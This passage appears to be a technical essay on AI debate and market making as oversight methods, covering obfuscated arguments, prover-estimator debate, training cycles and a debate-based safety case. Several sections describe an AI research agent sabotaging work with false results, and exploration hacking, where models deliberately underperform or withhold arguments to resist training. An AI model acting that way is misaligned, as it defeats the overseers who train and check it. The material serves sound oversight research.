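Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible values of its smaller factor into ten ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these ten statements is false, but not which. Whichever range he picks, Alice divides it into ten again, and he has almost no chance of guessing right every time.

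Alice's false claim wins against every strategy Bob can compute. The verdict is also stable in the sense used here, because neither debater can find the factor that would overturn it. The judge can't solve the problem by siding with Bob whenever he doubts Alice. If the number were prime, Alice could present the same ten ranges and be right, and a dishonest Bob could pretend to doubt her.

This can also happen without anybody planning it. In a physics debate that Barnes and colleagues describe, a researcher argued both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water further. Arguing the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. She was confident this argument was wrong, because its conclusion would allow a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't find the mistake.

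An argument can be obfuscated without a hidden factor. Suppose Alice and Bob have to count something over a huge range, and each can count only small stretches exactly. Alice claims eight more than the true total. She estimates the count for each half and adjusts the estimates so that they sum to her claim, which spreads the error over both. Bob's own estimates aren't precise enough to show where the errors are, so each round he picks a half at random and loses about half of the errors. After three rounds, about one error is left. If the debate needs 20 rounds to reach a stretch they can count, the chance that this stretch contains an error is about 1 in 130,000.

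### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by no longer asking Bob to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator, who only has to say how likely each of her claims is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers "yes" or "no", and Bob gives the probability that the answer is "yes". Alice receives a small initial reward, which is larger on average the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
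2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She also splits the question into subclaims, which imply an answer to it under a rule fixed in advance.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of them is.
4. The rules compare Bob's earlier estimate with what his new ones imply. Alice gains in proportion to the difference if she named the right direction, and loses by it if she named the wrong one.
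5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat the process from step 2, using Bob's estimate for that subclaim.
6. After the last split, a person judges the remaining claim, and the rules compare Bob's estimate with that judgement.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses, and the stakes rise by a fixed factor each round.

Suppose again that the number has two large prime factors. Alice says that it is prime, and Bob puts the probability of this at 0, so she gets no initial reward. She presents her ten ranges. Bob says that exactly one of them contains a factor and that each is equally likely to, so each has a 90% chance of containing none. These estimates agree with his first one. To gain anything, Alice has to identify a range where 90% is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. She doesn't know where the factor is either, so she gains nothing on average. She would have done better to say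 at the start that the number wasn't prime.

A dishonest Bob could exploit the same rules. If the number is prime and he gives the same estimates, Alice knows that all ten ranges are empty, but each estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, so her reward for being right is tiny. He can spread his error even more thinly when she splits a range again.

The theorem therefore requires stable arguments. A way of splitting a question is ρ-stable if small errors in the subclaims can't add up to a much larger error in the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. (This stability is a property of arguments and has nothing to do with a stable verdict.)

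For example, suppose Alice claims that most of 60 studies support a drug, and 40 of them do. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. To deny the conclusion, Bob must therefore lower his estimates for the supporting studies by a quarter on average, so ρ is 4 and the change is too large to hide. If the conclusion instead requires all 60 studies to be sound, he needs to lower each estimate by only one sixtieth, and ρ is 60.

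The main theorem has two parts, where d is the number of times that Alice splits a claim:

- An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim in a ρ-stable argument gets an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful Bob is.
- For every Alice, there is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. This Bob needs more computation than Alice, but only by a limited factor.

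With three splits and a ρ of 4, an honest Alice is guaranteed at least 1/256. With a ρ of 60, she would be guaranteed only about 1 in 13 million, which is far too small a difference to train on.

The second part doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument can make an honest Alice lose but can't help a dishonest one. Many correct proofs are unstable, since one bad step would invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims as formal proofs for a computer to check, and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

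The equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader. If she has stable arguments she can follow through on for all but a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, she answers more than a share 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every such equilibrium, even an approximate one. This condition is demanding, since guaranteeing 95% correct answers with three splits and a ρ of 4 means she can lack such an argument on only one question in 25,600.

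The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists, without giving a practical way to train him. It starts him with equal probabilities for every combination of answers. Whenever some pattern in Alice's choices separates his estimates from the truth, the proof corrects them, and this repeats until no such pattern remains. Nobody could train a debater this way, because each correction requires the true answers.

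Bob could also be very large. The limit on his size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split, which rules out 60 studies at once. With six studies, three splits and the accuracy just described, the limit is roughly 10^16 calls to Alice times the length of the question, ignoring constant factors. A much smaller Bob might do just as well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists. In *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), small language models trained on the game didn't learn the honest equilibrium.

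The theorem in the original 2025 paper was wrong because its definition of stability contained a mistake. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the mistake, and are now co-authors of the corrected July 2026 version.

### Penalising arguments that are too sensitive

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published a different protocol in October 2026. Li and colleagues have Alice split a claim into subclaims and say which are true. Bob can object that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, and she loses if he is right. Otherwise he picks a subclaim by weighted random choice, and Alice must split it. After the last split, a person judges the remaining claim.

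Suppose again that Alice says 40 of 60 papers support a conclusion that needs a majority. If the conclusion is false, she is wrong about at least ten of those 40. Bob can pick one of the 40 at random, without knowing anything about the papers, and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding an error. If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support it, one error is enough to change the result, and a random pick may catch her only one time in 50. Bob can therefore object to a margin that narrow.

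For other kinds of argument, Li and colleagues use a measure called fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion weighs at least 1 in total. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. With 40 papers out of 60, each of the 40 gets a weight of 1/10 and ρ is 4, as before. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false subclaims must weigh at least 1 out of a total of ρ. Picking a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight therefore finds a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.

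Over d splits, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With three splits and a ρ of 4, that minimum is 1 in 64. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so a single loss in repeated debates can count against her. About 290 debates are enough to catch a liar with 99% probability, whereas checking everything would mean judging all 216,000 claims left after the last split.

Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for each individual question, and honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. However, if Bob knew which subclaim was false, he would do better to pick it than to choose at random. With enough repetitions, he would gain almost nothing by doing so, because the random method already wins nearly every time.

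Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that the only way to learn what people would say is to ask them. In the example with three splits, any method that is right 99% of the time needs at least 63 human judgements, including any that Bob uses to find the flaw. Doubly-efficient debate needs only a constant number, which is consistent with this result because its honest debater has already worked through the whole argument and can predict the judgements.

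An ordinary computer program could play Bob's part in the new protocol. He adds no evidence and doesn't use his ability to solve problems. Li and colleagues ask whether using that ability could get past the limit. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead removes Bob, so that a single AI system proves its answer to the judge. According to Li and colleagues, this works if the answer survives errors in a small fraction of the human judgements, or if those judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern.

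For sums, the debate is short only because Bob can add up each half and see which one is wrong. Both halves have to be right, so ρ is 2. If a list of a million numbers had a single wrong entry and Bob picked a half at random in each of 20 rounds, he would have about a one in a million chance of reaching it, so he might as well check the whole list.

### Why rounds hardly matter in persuasion theory

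The judge in the persuasion models reasons perfectly and wouldn't need a debate to add up a list. The numbers determine the total, so the judge is certain of 118 before Alice or Bob speaks. These models leave out the work of drawing conclusions, which is the sole subject of the complexity results.

The two theories disagree about rounds because they assume different limits on the judge. When the judge lacks only facts, and a speaker can disclose any number of them at once, the first speaker can reveal everything that later replies would have brought out. When the question is too large to check, Alice can still put all her working for a million numbers into one move, but the judge can't read it all. Rounds let Bob choose the 20 lines the judge will check.

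The theories predict the same equilibrium, in which Alice states the true total and Bob, like the defence lawyer in the trial, can do nothing to change the outcome. But Alice is honest because Bob would know where to find the error in a false total, whereas the prosecutor is honest because the defence lawyer could add evidence.

In the feature debates of Kovařík and Carey, more rounds help simply because the judge sees more facts. The procedure in which a judge hears only two of five points is closer to the addition debate, because its reply tests a claim.

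In an AI debate about a large codebase, the judge hasn't seen most of the code and couldn't follow all of it anyway. Extra rounds help most when the opponent can tell which part of an argument is false and the judge can check the part the debate ends on. If the opponent can only guess which part is false, each extra round is another chance to lose track of the flaw.

Each check gives the judge another chance to make a mistake, but the theorems about debate treat human judgement as correct by definition. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) drop this assumption for a person who questions a single AI system. They find conditions under which several small checks reach a target accuracy that one large check with the same total effort can't. In their example, five small random tests of a matrix multiplication reach the target but redoing the multiplication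 doesn't, though they assumed rather than measured how hard people would find each task.

More checks make it harder for a false claim to get through, but they also give the judge more chances to reject a true one by mistake. A judge who gets each addition right 99% of the time, independently of the others, has only about an 82% chance of getting all 20 additions for a million numbers right.

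## Training debaters by alternating best responses

Backward induction finds the best play for both sides within a single debate, as in Kovařík and Carey's alternating maximum and minimum. This describes only how perfect debaters would play, so a developer still has to train debaters to play that way. The debaters can also take turns training. In the simplest scheme, Bob trains against the current version of Alice until he finds his best response to her. Alice then trains against the new Bob, Bob trains against the new Alice, and so on.

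On its turn in training, a debater replaces its whole strategy, including what it would say in debates that haven't happened yet, whereas a turn in a debate only adds one statement to the transcript. Training stops when neither debater can do better by changing its strategy, which means they are in a Nash equilibrium, but this may never happen.

### Arguments that beat each other in a circle

Suppose Alice and Bob each prepare one argument and submit them at the same moment. An argument can rely on a witness, a document or an expert. The judge usually trusts a document over a witness's memory. An expert can often cast doubt on a document, and a witness who was there often seems more convincing than an expert who wasn't. In this invented example, Alice's chances of winning are these:

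| | Bob uses a witness | Bob uses a document | Bob uses an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice uses a witness | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Alice uses a document | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Alice uses an expert | 40% | 60% | 50% |

Alice starts with the witness and Bob with the expert. They then take turns to train:

| Turn | Who trains | Opponent's argument | Best response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
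| 1 | Bob | Witness | Document | 40% to 80% |
| 2 | Alice | Document | Expert | 20% to 60% |
| 3 | Bob | Expert | Witness | 40% to 60% |
| 4 | Alice | Witness | Document | 40% to 80% |
| 5 | Bob | Document | Expert | 20% to 60% |
| 6 | Alice | Expert | Witness | 40% to 60% |

After six turns, both debaters are back where they started, and the seventh turn repeats the first. Each training run looks like a success because it raises one debater's win rate by at least 20 percentage points, but neither debater has improved by the end of the cycle.

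The game does have an equilibrium, in which both debaters choose at random. Let w, d and e be the probabilities that Bob uses the witness, the document and the expert. Alice's witness has a win rate 30 percentage points below even against the document and 10 above even against the expert, so it wins half the time overall when 30d = 10e. Her document wins half the time when 30w = 10e. So Bob must use the expert three times as often as each of the others, which means 20% witness, 20% document and 60% expert. Against this mixture, each of Alice's arguments wins half the time, so she can't gain by changing. The same mixture works for Alice.

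Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, trace this kind of failure to a hidden assumption in self-play, where a model trains against its own latest version. The assumption is that a version that beats the previous one also beats all the earlier ones. This is true in a transitive game, where each player has a single level of strength. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between trained agents is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and add that few games are purely one or the other. *NeuPL* (2022) reports that a model trained by self-play on rock-paper-scissors, a purely cyclic game, cycled through the strategies indefinitely.

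Debate probably has some arguments that are better than others whatever the opponent does, and some tactics that work only until the opponent learns how to answer them.

### A good argument that is never the best reply

Alternating best responses can also miss an equilibrium in which neither debater randomizes. Suppose each debater has a fourth option of giving the judge a full and honest account of the evidence. This wins 58% of the time against each of the other three arguments, and half the time against itself. The only equilibrium is now for both debaters to give the full account, because every other argument loses to it on average.

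The sequence in the table doesn't change. The full account would win 58% against the witness, but the document wins 80%. The best specialised reply wins 60% against the document or the expert. The full account is never the best reply to the opponent's current strategy, so neither debater adopts it.

One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which a model trains against a mixture of all its earlier versions. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) notes that this can avoid cycles. Suppose version 1 uses the witness and each later version faces an equal mixture of its predecessors. Versions 2, 3 and 4 all use the document, so version 5 faces one version that uses the witness and three that use the document. Against this mixture, the document would win 57.5% of the time and the full account 58%. Version 5 therefore switches to the full account, and no later version has a reason to switch away from it.

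Another remedy is to compare versions of Alice by how often each wins after Bob has retrained against her. She then wins 20% of the time with the witness, 40% with the document or the expert, and 50% with the full account. This treats Alice as the leader in a Stackelberg game, as prover-estimator debate does. It gives the right answer here, but each comparison requires training a new Bob.

Both remedies depend on the debate being zero-sum. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) cites a 1964 proof by Lloyd Shapley that responding to the whole history doesn't always lead to equilibrium. His example isn't zero-sum, so two debaters who share some aims might cycle even if they train on their whole history.

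### What low regret guarantees

Regret measures how much a learner loses by not using the best single argument from the start. Over the six turns of the original cycle, Alice wins 20%, 60%, 40%, 80%, 40% and 60% of the time, an average of 50%. If she had used the document throughout, she would have won 56.7% of the time. Her regret is therefore 6.7 percentage points per turn, however often the cycle repeats.

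For a low-regret learner, this average falls towards zero against any opponent. A common method, multiplicative weights, gives each argument a weight and chooses arguments at random in proportion to their weights. It then raises the weights of arguments that would have done well.

In a zero-sum game, the debaters' average play is close to equilibrium when both have low average regret. Suppose Alice has won 50% of the time, with an average regret of 2 percentage points for her and 3 for Bob. Then no single argument would win her more than 52% of the time against the mixture of arguments Bob has used, and no single argument of Bob's would hold her below 47% against the mixture she has used. If both now use these mixtures, neither can gain more than 5 points by switching to another argument. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) states that, in general, the average strategies approach equilibrium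 as fast as the two players' combined average regret falls.

This guarantee covers the average of all the strategies the debaters have used, which can be very different from the last one. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that in one randomized version of the method, play concentrates around single strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, that means mostly playing one move at a time, while the equilibrium is to play all three equally often.

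Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning*, show that the problem affects a broad class of methods. In games with two moves per player and a single equilibrium, in which both players randomise, the players' current strategies can't settle at that equilibrium if both use methods whose regret grows as slowly as possible and which satisfy some technical conditions. One player's strategy will keep fluctuating even if the other is already playing its equilibrium strategy. The other player's random moves will by chance favour one option, just as repeated tosses of a fair coin build up a surplus of heads or tails, and a learner with the lowest possible regret has to react to surpluses of that size.

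Some methods that give recent moves extra weight converge if each player can see the other's exact probabilities. Muthukumar and colleagues show that these methods don't converge when the players see only each other's moves, which is closer to training on sampled debates. But the proof doesn't apply when the equilibrium is a single strategy, as it is with the full account.

### Deploying only the last model

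Developers usually deploy one model, and in a game with cycles that model may not represent the training run well. Suppose training produces twenty versions of Alice, of which nineteen always answer correctly and one never does. On average they are right 95% of the time, but the last version may be the one that is always wrong.

The developer could get the average behaviour by keeping all twenty versions and picking one at random for each question. Averaging their weights wouldn't do this, because the resulting network might behave like none of them. Balduzzi and colleagues make the population of agents itself the goal of training. In their experiments with games about dividing limited resources, methods that trained each new agent against a mixture of the existing ones did much better than self-play.

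Even the average is reliable only if the game stays roughly the same. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) shows that the average may fail to converge when the payoffs change in a repeating pattern, even if the equilibrium stays the same. A developer who changes the judge or the mix of questions during training might lose the guarantee of convergence.

### A game with too many sentences

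Multiplicative weights would need a weight for every argument a debater could write. In the talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) put the number of strategies in a debate at perhaps 2^1000, which is too many for any computer to list.

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes using the AI system itself as a best-response oracle. The paper assumes that the system can take the opponent's past strategies and return the single statement that would have done best against them. This removes the need to list every statement, but it isn't enough for low regret. Hazan and Tomer Koren had earlier shown that any efficient method using such an oracle may have regret of around √N, where N is the number of possible statements. For a debate with 2^1000 possible statements, that is around 2^500.

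The solution is a smooth best-response oracle, which adds a random bonus to each statement's total score and returns the statement with the highest result. The bonus makes the probability of each choice change only gradually. Without it, a debater whose arguments are nearly tied may change its choice completely after one more debate, and an opponent can predict the change and exploit it.

The method is called Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, and its total regret over T rounds is at most of order √(T ln N). This bound grows slowly with N, since ln N is only about 693 when N is 2^1000. For that N, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and ignoring constant factors, the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 after about 69,000 rounds and to 0.01 after 100 times as many.

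Chen and colleagues also give a new algorithm that limits a second kind of regret, which matters mainly when a game isn't zero-sum. In a run of 69,000 rounds, it needs nearly a million oracle calls per round. Hazan called the algorithm "not yet practical" in his talk. Both methods' assumption that an oracle can find the best of 2^1000 statements is an even bigger obstacle, because finding that statement is most of the difficulty of debating well. A language model can suggest a good reply, but nobody can check that it is the best one.

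Chen and colleagues also ran a small experiment to see whether randomness helps debaters. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 reading-comprehension questions. Only the debaters could see the text. One argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one, for up to five rounds. After each round, the judge gave the probability that each answer was correct, and the debaters saw these probabilities.

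The baseline had no added randomness, so the debaters and the judge always chose the most likely next word. The researchers compared it with three variants:

- The debaters saw the judge's probabilities with random errors, typically of about 20 percentage points.
- The debaters chose their words with some randomness.
- The debaters had both kinds of randomness.

All three variants produced more correct verdicts than the baseline, but only the combined variant's improvement was statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.045). The combined variant also reduced the number of debates in which the judge gave no answer.

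This is weak evidence for the theory. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.09, and the researchers tried three variants on only 100 questions. More importantly, they didn't train any debaters, so the experiment can't show whether a smooth oracle stops training from cycling. The randomness may simply have made the debaters less repetitive.

### A safety case that depends on equilibrium

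A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. They would train the agent through debate, with prover-estimator debate in mind, and defend four claims:

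1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes errors on only a small fraction of questions.
3. The error rate stays low while the agent is in use, because training continues.
4. The agent can't do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The equilibrium in the first claim is between the two debaters' policies. A debater's policy is everything its weights would make it say in every debate. The equilibrium is approximate if neither debater could gain more than a small amount by switching policies. It is global if this holds for every policy available to them, and local if it holds only for policies close to the current ones.

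A local equilibrium can leave a much better strategy undiscovered. Suppose Bob wins 40% of his debates. If he learns to search old contracts but not to explain what he finds, he wastes turns and his win rate falls to 35%. If he learns to explain contracts but has none to show, it stays at 40%. With both skills he would win 70%. Training that rewards small improvements won't teach him both, so Alice keeps winning debates that he could win with a document he is able to find. These verdicts aren't stable, even though training has settled. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that self-play can stall this way even when the game has no cycles.

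### Evidence that training has reached equilibrium

Buhl and colleagues divide the first claim into three parts. First, a pair of models with realistic computing power must exist at the equilibrium, which would need a mathematical proof. Second, training must have reached at least a local equilibrium, as evidenced by shrinking gains from further training and outputs that look reasonable. Third, the local equilibrium must also be global, for which they offer much less support. They cite efficient algorithms for Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table, but acknowledge that debate isn't such a game.

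Smaller gains are better evidence if the developer measures them correctly. In the witness, document and expert game, Alice's average win rate over a full cycle is always 50%, the same as in equilibrium, so a flat average doesn't rule out cycling. A better test, which Buhl and colleagues suggest for a related purpose, is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If she is using the witness when her training stops, Bob's win rate soon rises to 80%, which shows that she hadn't reached equilibrium. But if Bob doesn't improve, his training may be unable to find the winning reply.

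Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that in prover-estimator debate, a developer can also tell from Alice's payoff whether training has worked. In the earlier example, an honest Alice can guarantee an average payoff of 1/256. If Alice is right half the time, Bob at his best can limit her to about half that. This test requires Bob to be close to his best, since a dishonest Alice can earn a high payoff from a weak opponent.

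The approximation must also be extremely close. To guarantee 95% correct answers in the same example, the theorem requires that neither debater could gain as much as 1/25,600 by changing strategy, on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. If payoffs vary by about 0.1 from one debate to the next, a developer would have to average about 6.5 million debates to reduce the sampling error to that size. Measuring this directly is probably impractical, although the true error rate could be much lower than the theorem guarantees.

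### Evidence that equilibrium means few errors

The second claim compares the trained agent with an imaginary process, M, that explores every argument and counterargument and puts each final question to a human judge or a model of one. M is far too large to run. Buhl and colleagues would use a proof about the debate rules to show that, in equilibrium, the agent's answers match those of M with small disturbances. The theorem about Stackelberg equilibria in prover-estimator debate is a result of this general kind, but it requires stable arguments.

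They would then have to show that M itself is usually right. Trial debates on mathematical questions could test the judges' accuracy, because the correct answers are known, but judges may do worse on questions whose answers nobody can check. Some research decisions also depend on experience that is hard to spell out as a chain of reasons. Buhl and colleagues do not yet list any evidence that small disturbances would leave M's answers unchanged.

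The first two claims are useful only together. A proof that honest answers win in equilibrium applies only if training reaches an equilibrium, and reaching one doesn't help if the judges reward false answers there.

Continuing to train the agent while it is in use would only partly make up for training that still cycles. If the agent goes through all its versions during use, its error rate will be close to their average. But the fourth claim holds only if the errors are also spread out. In the sketch, the agent works in a sealed datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a paper, and starts afresh. An average error rate of 1% could mean that one run in a hundred is wrong throughout, which might be enough to sabotage the research done in that run.

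### Arguments that a debater avoids trying

Buhl and colleagues think exploration hacking is the main threat to the first claim, though they call this "mostly a hunch". A model hacks exploration when it avoids trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces that strategy. For example, Bob may know a good counterargument that he doesn't want people to learn about.

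Suppose a counterargument would defeat one of Alice's false claims, but Bob would use it in only one debate in a million. If 100,000 training debates give him a chance to use it, there is about a 90% chance that he never does, and training can't reward an argument he never makes. Bob's gains then level off, Alice keeps her false claim, and both debaters' outputs look reasonable. Training appears to have reached a local equilibrium, even though Bob could overturn the verdict with a single statement.

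Freezing Alice and training Bob for longer doesn't solve this if Bob still holds back. Training a copy of Bob may not help either, because the copy may avoid the same argument. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed that this behaviour is possible: they built models that resisted training by deliberately underperforming on chosen tasks. They also found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about limiting their exploration when they know enough about how they are being trained.

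The sketch therefore requires evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees. They don't yet know how to provide such guarantees. One idea is to have a trusted model attempt each debate many times and count only its best attempt. If its best attempts do better than Bob usually does, Bob has probably missed a better way to play. But a trusted model is likely to be weaker than Bob, so it may not find arguments that only Bob could make.

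The UK government's AI Security Institute published the sketch on a forum, where one commenter argued that this requirement contains most of the original problem. An AI system might know a password that people could easily check but that trial and error would never find. A method that always made the system reveal such things would amount to making it share any knowledge that people can verify. The objection is strongest against a guarantee for every question. The sketch allows some errors, so it only needs to rule out withheld arguments that would change the verdict on more than a small share of questions.

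The same commenter expects that further training will always make debaters somewhat better at winning. If so, a developer cannot wait for them to stop improving and will need another way to decide when they are good enough for the guarantee to apply.

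## Repeating the exchange until the judge's view settles

Training two debaters to equilibrium means waiting until neither can improve its strategy. In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger (2020) instead proposed waiting until a forecast of the judge's final view stops changing.

His method uses two AI models with different jobs. The predictor forecasts what the judge will believe at the end of the exchange. The adversary supplies the arguments and can switch sides whenever it likes. For a yes-or-no question, a training run goes as follows:

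1. The predictor forecasts the probability that the judge will finally give to "yes".
2. The adversary adds the statement that moves this forecast furthest, in either direction. It can query the predictor to find out what would move it.
3. The predictor reads the statement and makes a new forecast.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the forecast stops changing or the run reaches a set length.
5. The judge reads everything the adversary wrote and gives a final probability.

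After training, the developer deploys the predictor and discards the adversary. For open-ended questions, the predictor gives a probability for each answer the judge might write.

Each model has its own loss, a number it is trained to minimize. Let p be the current forecast, p′ the next one and p* the judge's final probability.

- The predictor's loss is −p* ln p − (1 − p*) ln(1 − p), known as cross-entropy. It is smallest when p equals p*.
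- The adversary's loss is −|p′ − p|, so its reward is the distance the forecast moves in that step.

Take the pump case again, with the question of whether the pumps came on time. One adversary now has the whole file, the judge has already seen the delivery note of 4 March, and each statement can contain one document. A half-trained predictor might produce these invented numbers, with the judge ending at 0.05:

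| Forecast | Predictor's loss | What the adversary adds | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.16 | Contract with a deadline of 1 March | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.22 | Amendment moving the deadline to 8 March | 0.75 |
| 0.85 | 1.81 | Site log showing that the right pumps came on 12 March | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | Nothing that matters | 0 |

The second forecast was nearly right, but only by luck, because the predictor hadn't allowed for the amendment or the log. Training compares every forecast in the run with the judge's final view, so a better predictor would predict 0.05 from the start, and the contract would no longer change its forecast.

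### What a settled forecast guarantees

The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a share costs 70 cents and pays $1 if the pumps came on time. Somebody who holds the contract can buy the opposite share for 30 cents and then publish the contract. If the first share falls to 10 cents, the opposite one is worth 90 cents. A steady price therefore suggests that nobody is still holding back such a document. Hubinger argues by the same reasoning that no single further argument would move a settled forecast much, because the adversary would already have used it.

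The predictor's target is the judge's final view, which may differ from the truth. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, 2023) proposes a market with a similar target, for questions whose answers nobody can check. The market ends at random and pays most traders according to how well they predicted the last trader's report. Honest reporting is an equilibrium in this market because the last trader has seen all the earlier forecasts and therefore has the most information. In market making, an adversary chooses what the judge sees, so a later view isn't necessarily better.

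A settled forecast resembles a stable verdict, but it is in one way harder to achieve, because the adversary is rewarded equally for moving the forecast up or down. The adversary therefore has no reason to hide the amendment from a judge who has just seen the contract.

But the guarantee covers only single arguments. In an earlier version of the pump case, Alice needed both a payroll record and a gate log to answer one objection. If neither document affects the verdict alone, an adversary that looks one step ahead may never submit either. The forecast would then be settled, even though the two together would overturn the verdict. A good predictor can partly fix this. If it was trained on runs in which the gate log followed the payroll record, it will raise its forecast as soon as the payroll record appears, and the adversary will earn its reward immediately.

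Hubinger expects the result to be very similar to the equilibrium of debate. The main difference he sees is that two debaters expose the judge to the two most convincing positions, whereas the adversary can raise any position that might convince the judge. This matters little for a yes-or-no question, which has only two answers to defend. He later commented that the market-making equilibrium was probably better, though he didn't believe this very strongly. Either method can settle on a false answer if the judge finds the false arguments more convincing.

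He also borrows cross-examination from debate, so that later versions of the adversary can question or inspect earlier ones. Exposing an earlier lie moves the forecast a lot, so it earns a large reward. Once the predictor learns that lies get exposed, a lie no longer moves the forecast, so it earns no reward.

### Whether the forecast can settle at all

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted in the comments that training would reach this equilibrium. If the adversary can always say something that would change the judge's answer, even if it is true, no forecast can be final.

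His example is a list of 100 numbers that add up to about 1,000. The adversary claims to have picked two at random, 20 and 30, and concludes that the total should be about 2,500. It actually chose two of the largest. If this changes the judge's estimate even slightly, the adversary has a reason to say it. Hubinger replied that another argument should exist that undoes the effect, and that a predictor who foresees this won't change its prediction. Shah answered that this works only if the judge has time to hear all the arguments and counterarguments.

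Shah also described a case without any false statements. Somebody flips many coins, and the question is how many show heads. Both models can see all the coins, but the judge sees only one per statement and counts half a head for each coin that stays hidden.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 coins show heads and the adversary can make ten statements. If the adversary shows a random coin each time, each coin moves the judge's estimate by half a head. The predictor can't anticipate which coin comes next, so the first coin moves its forecast by 0.4955 heads. The adversary therefore keeps earning nearly 0.5 per statement, and the forecast doesn't settle.

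The forecast can also be far from the truth. If 600 of the coins showed heads, the judge would end with an estimate of about 501 after seeing ten random coins, and a well-trained predictor would forecast that estimate.

The problem might remain even if there is time to show every coin. If the adversary always showed them all, the predictor would give the right number from the start and the adversary would earn nothing. Shah suggested that the adversary would do better to show a random coin some of the time and nothing otherwise. The predictor then can't be sure what the judge will see, and the adversary earns something at each step.

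### What counts as a myopic adversary

Hubinger called this strategy "highly non-myopic". A myopic adversary, in his sense, takes the predictor as it is and makes the statement that gets the highest reward in the current step. It ignores later rewards and how its own usual behavior has shaped what the predictor learned. Shah's adversary holds back because of that effect on the predictor. Hubinger agreed that market making fails with such an adversary.

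A smaller invented case helps to test this reply. It has one coin, which shows heads, and the judge says 50% unless they see the coin. The adversary has one statement and can either show the coin or pass.

If the adversary always shows the coin, the best forecast is 100%. But the adversary would then earn 0.5 by passing, because the judge would end at 50%. If the adversary always passes, the best forecast is 50%, and it would earn 0.5 by showing the coin. In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, the adversary shows the coin half the time and the forecast is 75%, so it earns 0.25 whether it shows the coin or passes. If the two models alternated best responses, the forecast would jump between 50% and 100% forever.

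This adversary is myopic in Hubinger's sense, since it takes the forecast as given and considers only one step. It still randomises, so myopia alone doesn't answer Shah's objection.

Whether a longer exchange helps depends on whether the adversary is myopic. Suppose the adversary can make two statements. If it passes on the first, the forecast falls to 75%, and if it shows the coin, the forecast rises to 100%. A myopic adversary is indifferent only when the forecast starts halfway between these, at 87.5%. Each additional statement halves the gap between the starting forecast and 100%.

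An adversary that adds up its rewards would pass until its last statement. Passing early costs nothing and keeps the 0.25 it can earn at the end, while showing the coin early would earn no more and leave nothing to reveal. The opening forecasts in equilibrium are these:

| Statements available | Myopic adversary | Adversary that adds up its rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 75% |
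| 3 | 93.8% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.95% | 75% |

The problem of slow disclosure is older than market making. Hubinger found that his method resembled Katja Grace's proposal for buying the truth from a liar, which involves paying the liar whenever their information changes your mind. Paul Christiano had concluded that this was untenable, because a liar who plans ahead would split the information into tiny pieces to collect more payments. In the pump example, the adversary similarly earned 2.15 in total by showing one document at a time, but would have earned only 0.65 by putting the whole file into its first statement.

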